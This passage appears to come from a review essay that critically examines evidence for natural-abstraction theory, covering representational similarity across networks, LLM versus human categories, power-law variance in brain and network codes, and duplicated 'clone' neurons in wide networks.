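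Even so, two representations can organise the same information differently. Suppose one network records the sizes of three objects as 1, 10 and 30, and another records the logarithms of those sizes. The middle object's nearest neighbour is the smallest object in the first network and the largest in the second, even though each network's numbers can be calculated from the other's. Neighbour scores can therefore miss shared information. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about whether one agent's latent can be calculated from another's, and none of these three studies tested that directly.

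High scores are also ambiguous. Koepke and colleagues point out that networks trained on overlapping internet data should broadly agree. The networks all learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so their agreement might reflect human interests as much as the structure of the world. Natural-abstraction theory requires networks to agree when they learn from different examples of the same kind of thing, as babies do when they learn *dog* from different dogs.

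### Human categories

If people and language models both form natural abstractions, their categories should overlap. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,049 items that psychologists, including Rosch, had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s. They grouped the models' representations of these items with k-means, which assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest centre. The clusters matched the human categories much better than chance in every model they tested. But the models were weak at predicting which members people consider more typical of a category, such as an orange rather than a squash for fruit.

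Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress more aggressively than people, who keep more nuance. They scored each set of categories by

L = I(X;C) + βD,

where I(X;C) is the information that an item's category C gives about the item X, D is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category, and β, which they set to 1, weights the distance. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories.

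The method largely guarantees this result. K-means is designed to make D as small as possible for a given number of clusters, and Shani and colleagues measured D with the language models' own representations. Human categories would probably score worse on that measure even if they were ideal for the way people represent the same objects. The representations also came from the models' input layer, which stores one list of numbers for each word fragment, regardless of context. The experiment shows that even this first layer reflects broad human categories, but not how much code redundancy a person or a language model has.

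### Dependence among a network's features

Whitening gives every direction in a code the same variance. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, examined how variance is distributed in brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes. In most of the visual areas they studied, the direction with the nth largest variance had a variance roughly proportional to 1/n. If a code with 1,000 dimensions followed this rule exactly, the ten directions with the largest variance would have 39% of the total, compared with 1% after whitening. Some higher visual areas did not follow the rule, although they seemed to use more dimensions overall.

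Ghosh and colleagues found a similar difference in artificial networks. A network trained with the Barlow Twins loss also had variances that fell as a power of n, even though that loss penalises correlation between outputs. After further training to name the objects in pictures, the network became more accurate, but its variances no longer followed a power law. The researchers suggest that general-purpose representations keep structure at every scale, while specialised ones suppress whatever the task doesn't need. The higher visual areas might be specialised too, but the scans show only that they depart from the power law, as the network did.

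These results rule out complete whitening in most of those areas, but they don't show that the features are dependent. Independent features can have unequal variances, which Barlow's hypothesis allows. The scans also combine the activity of many neurons, so they can't show whether individual neurons carry the same information.

The same problem affects an argument that networks learn best with a moderate amount of redundancy. In *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025) trained a network to fill in hidden patches of pictures and added a penalty for redundancy. They measured redundancy as 1 − r/D, where D is the number of dimensions and r, the effective rank, is roughly the number of dimensions the network uses evenly. Then they tested how well a linear readout could sort pictures into 100 categories.

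| Weight of the penalty | Redundancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 36.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 41.4% |
| 500 | 0.19 | 39.6% |

Accuracy was highest at the intermediate level of redundancy, but four networks are too few to locate an optimum, and the penalty increased 50,000-fold between the last two. Most of the improvement came from removing redundancy, and the least redundant network was still more accurate than the two most redundant ones. Bi and colleagues prove that an intermediate optimum exists, but their proof assumes that error first falls and then rises as redundancy increases, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from the experiment.

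Their measure also differs from total correlation. Two independent units with variances of 1 and 0.01 have a total correlation of zero, but a redundancy of 0.47 on this measure, close to its maximum of 0.5 for two units. The penalty may therefore have helped by making the network use more dimensions, whether or not its units had been duplicating one another.

Ramos and colleagues found something closer to a trade-off in binary codes, where a fixed number of units is active for each picture. They compared four methods, and those that used their units most evenly, and so had the least of what Barlow called manifest redundancy, tended to preserve the similarities between pictures least well. One method, which uses only local learning rules like those proposed for the brain, used its units almost evenly and still kept some of the similarities. But similarity between pictures includes details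 that are irrelevant to any concept, so a code could lose much of it and still have the variables that matter for natural-abstraction theory.

### Clones in wide networks

The clearest duplication appears in networks with many more units than they need. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Above a critical width, the layer's neurons split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise, and the number of groups grew in proportion to the width. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), an extra neuron in a narrow network picks up a new feature of the data, while extra neurons in a wide network duplicate features it already represents.

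The clones make the network more accurate because it averages over them. If each group's estimate has independent noise with a variance of 1, the average of four has a variance of 0.25, so the typical error halves. If the noise matters and narrow networks are short of capacity, we would expect from efficient coding that narrow networks add new features and wide ones add copies.

But the clones appeared only when the network made no errors on its training data and the training included regularisation, which discourages overfitting. A common form of regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which could favour clones even if averaging away noise brought no benefit. A single connection with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. Four clones with weights of ¼ have the same combined effect on the output, but their total penalty is only 4 × (¼)² = ¼. Researchers could test the two explanations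 by varying the noise while keeping the width and the regularisation fixed. Efficient coding predicts more clones in noisier networks, whereas the penalty on weights gives no reason to expect a difference.
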